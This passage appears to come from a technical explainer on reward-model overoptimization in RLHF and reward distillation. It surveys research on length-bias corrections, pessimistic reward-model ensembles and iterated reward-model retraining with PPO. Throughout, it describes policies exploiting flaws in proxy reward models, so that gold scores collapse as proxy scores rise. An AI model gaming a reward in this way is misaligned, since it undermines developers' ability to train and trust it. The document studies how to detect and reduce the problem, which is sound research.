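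Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule this out. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same test results, and vary only the reference policy. In one case the correction works. In another it works but introduces a new bias, in a third it replaces one bias with another and makes the policy worse, and in the fourth it removes too much. Even testers who knew the true score of every response in the test set could not tell the four cases apart, because the trained policies produce responses outside that set.

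Lamparth and colleagues tested published corrections, including one that estimates how scores depend on length and subtracts the estimated effect. When they pooled all the responses to AlpacaEval prompts, this method cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the link to length was stronger than before the correction. This is a particular problem for distillation, because its targets are differences in score between responses to the same prompt.

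As a remedy, they recommend optimizing a policy against the corrected reward model, sampling from the policy, and measuring several possible biases along with answer quality. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all of that evidence. Following this advice in distillation requires generating and judging new responses, which offline training was meant to avoid.

### More than one reward model

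Fisch and colleagues also propose training against a set of reward models and maximizing the improvement over the reference policy according to whichever model rates that improvement lowest. In the example where one reward model gives C a 3, suppose a second correctly gives it a 0. At β = 1, the best policy by this pessimistic standard gives A, B and C probabilities of about 66%, 14% and 20%. C stays at its reference probability because the models score it differently, and the true score rises to 1.46 instead of falling to 0.96. If the set is too small, it may contain no good model, and if it is too varied, every change will score worse under at least one model and the policy will hardly change. The models also need to make different mistakes. In the summarization experiment, the reward models had different length biases, and the policy often ended up closest to a model whose bias was the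 opposite of the one in the policy's training data. Using several checkpoints of a single reward model instead brought no improvement. Dai and colleagues warn that reward models may all overrate the same unfamiliar responses, in which case even the lowest rating is too high.

### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also collect new labels on the trained policy's responses and fit a new reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, followed this process for four rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter proxy on the labels. They then used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

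The gap between the proxy's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same divergence. Training each proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it provided more data. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first proxy, so labels on the current policy's responses help too.

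Most variants gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in all of them. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again as the policy moved beyond the responses in the proxy's training data. New labels therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before the problem appeared, but did not remove it. Wolf and colleagues used PPO throughout, and a distilled policy might behave differently because the responses it generates during a round are not scored.

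The most reliable way to start each round was to return to the supervised fine-tuned model and train it against the newest reward model. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, a policy that had overoptimized could not recover, even with a better reward model, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and the model it had been trained from worked better on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

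This is a risk for methods such as REBEL that start each round from the latest policy. In the REBEL experiment where benchmark scores fell after the first round, the reward model also stayed fixed, so later rounds had no new labels to correct its mistakes. Fisch and colleagues' distillation method starts from a fixed reference policy, and developers who retrain the reward model can score the pairs again and start over.
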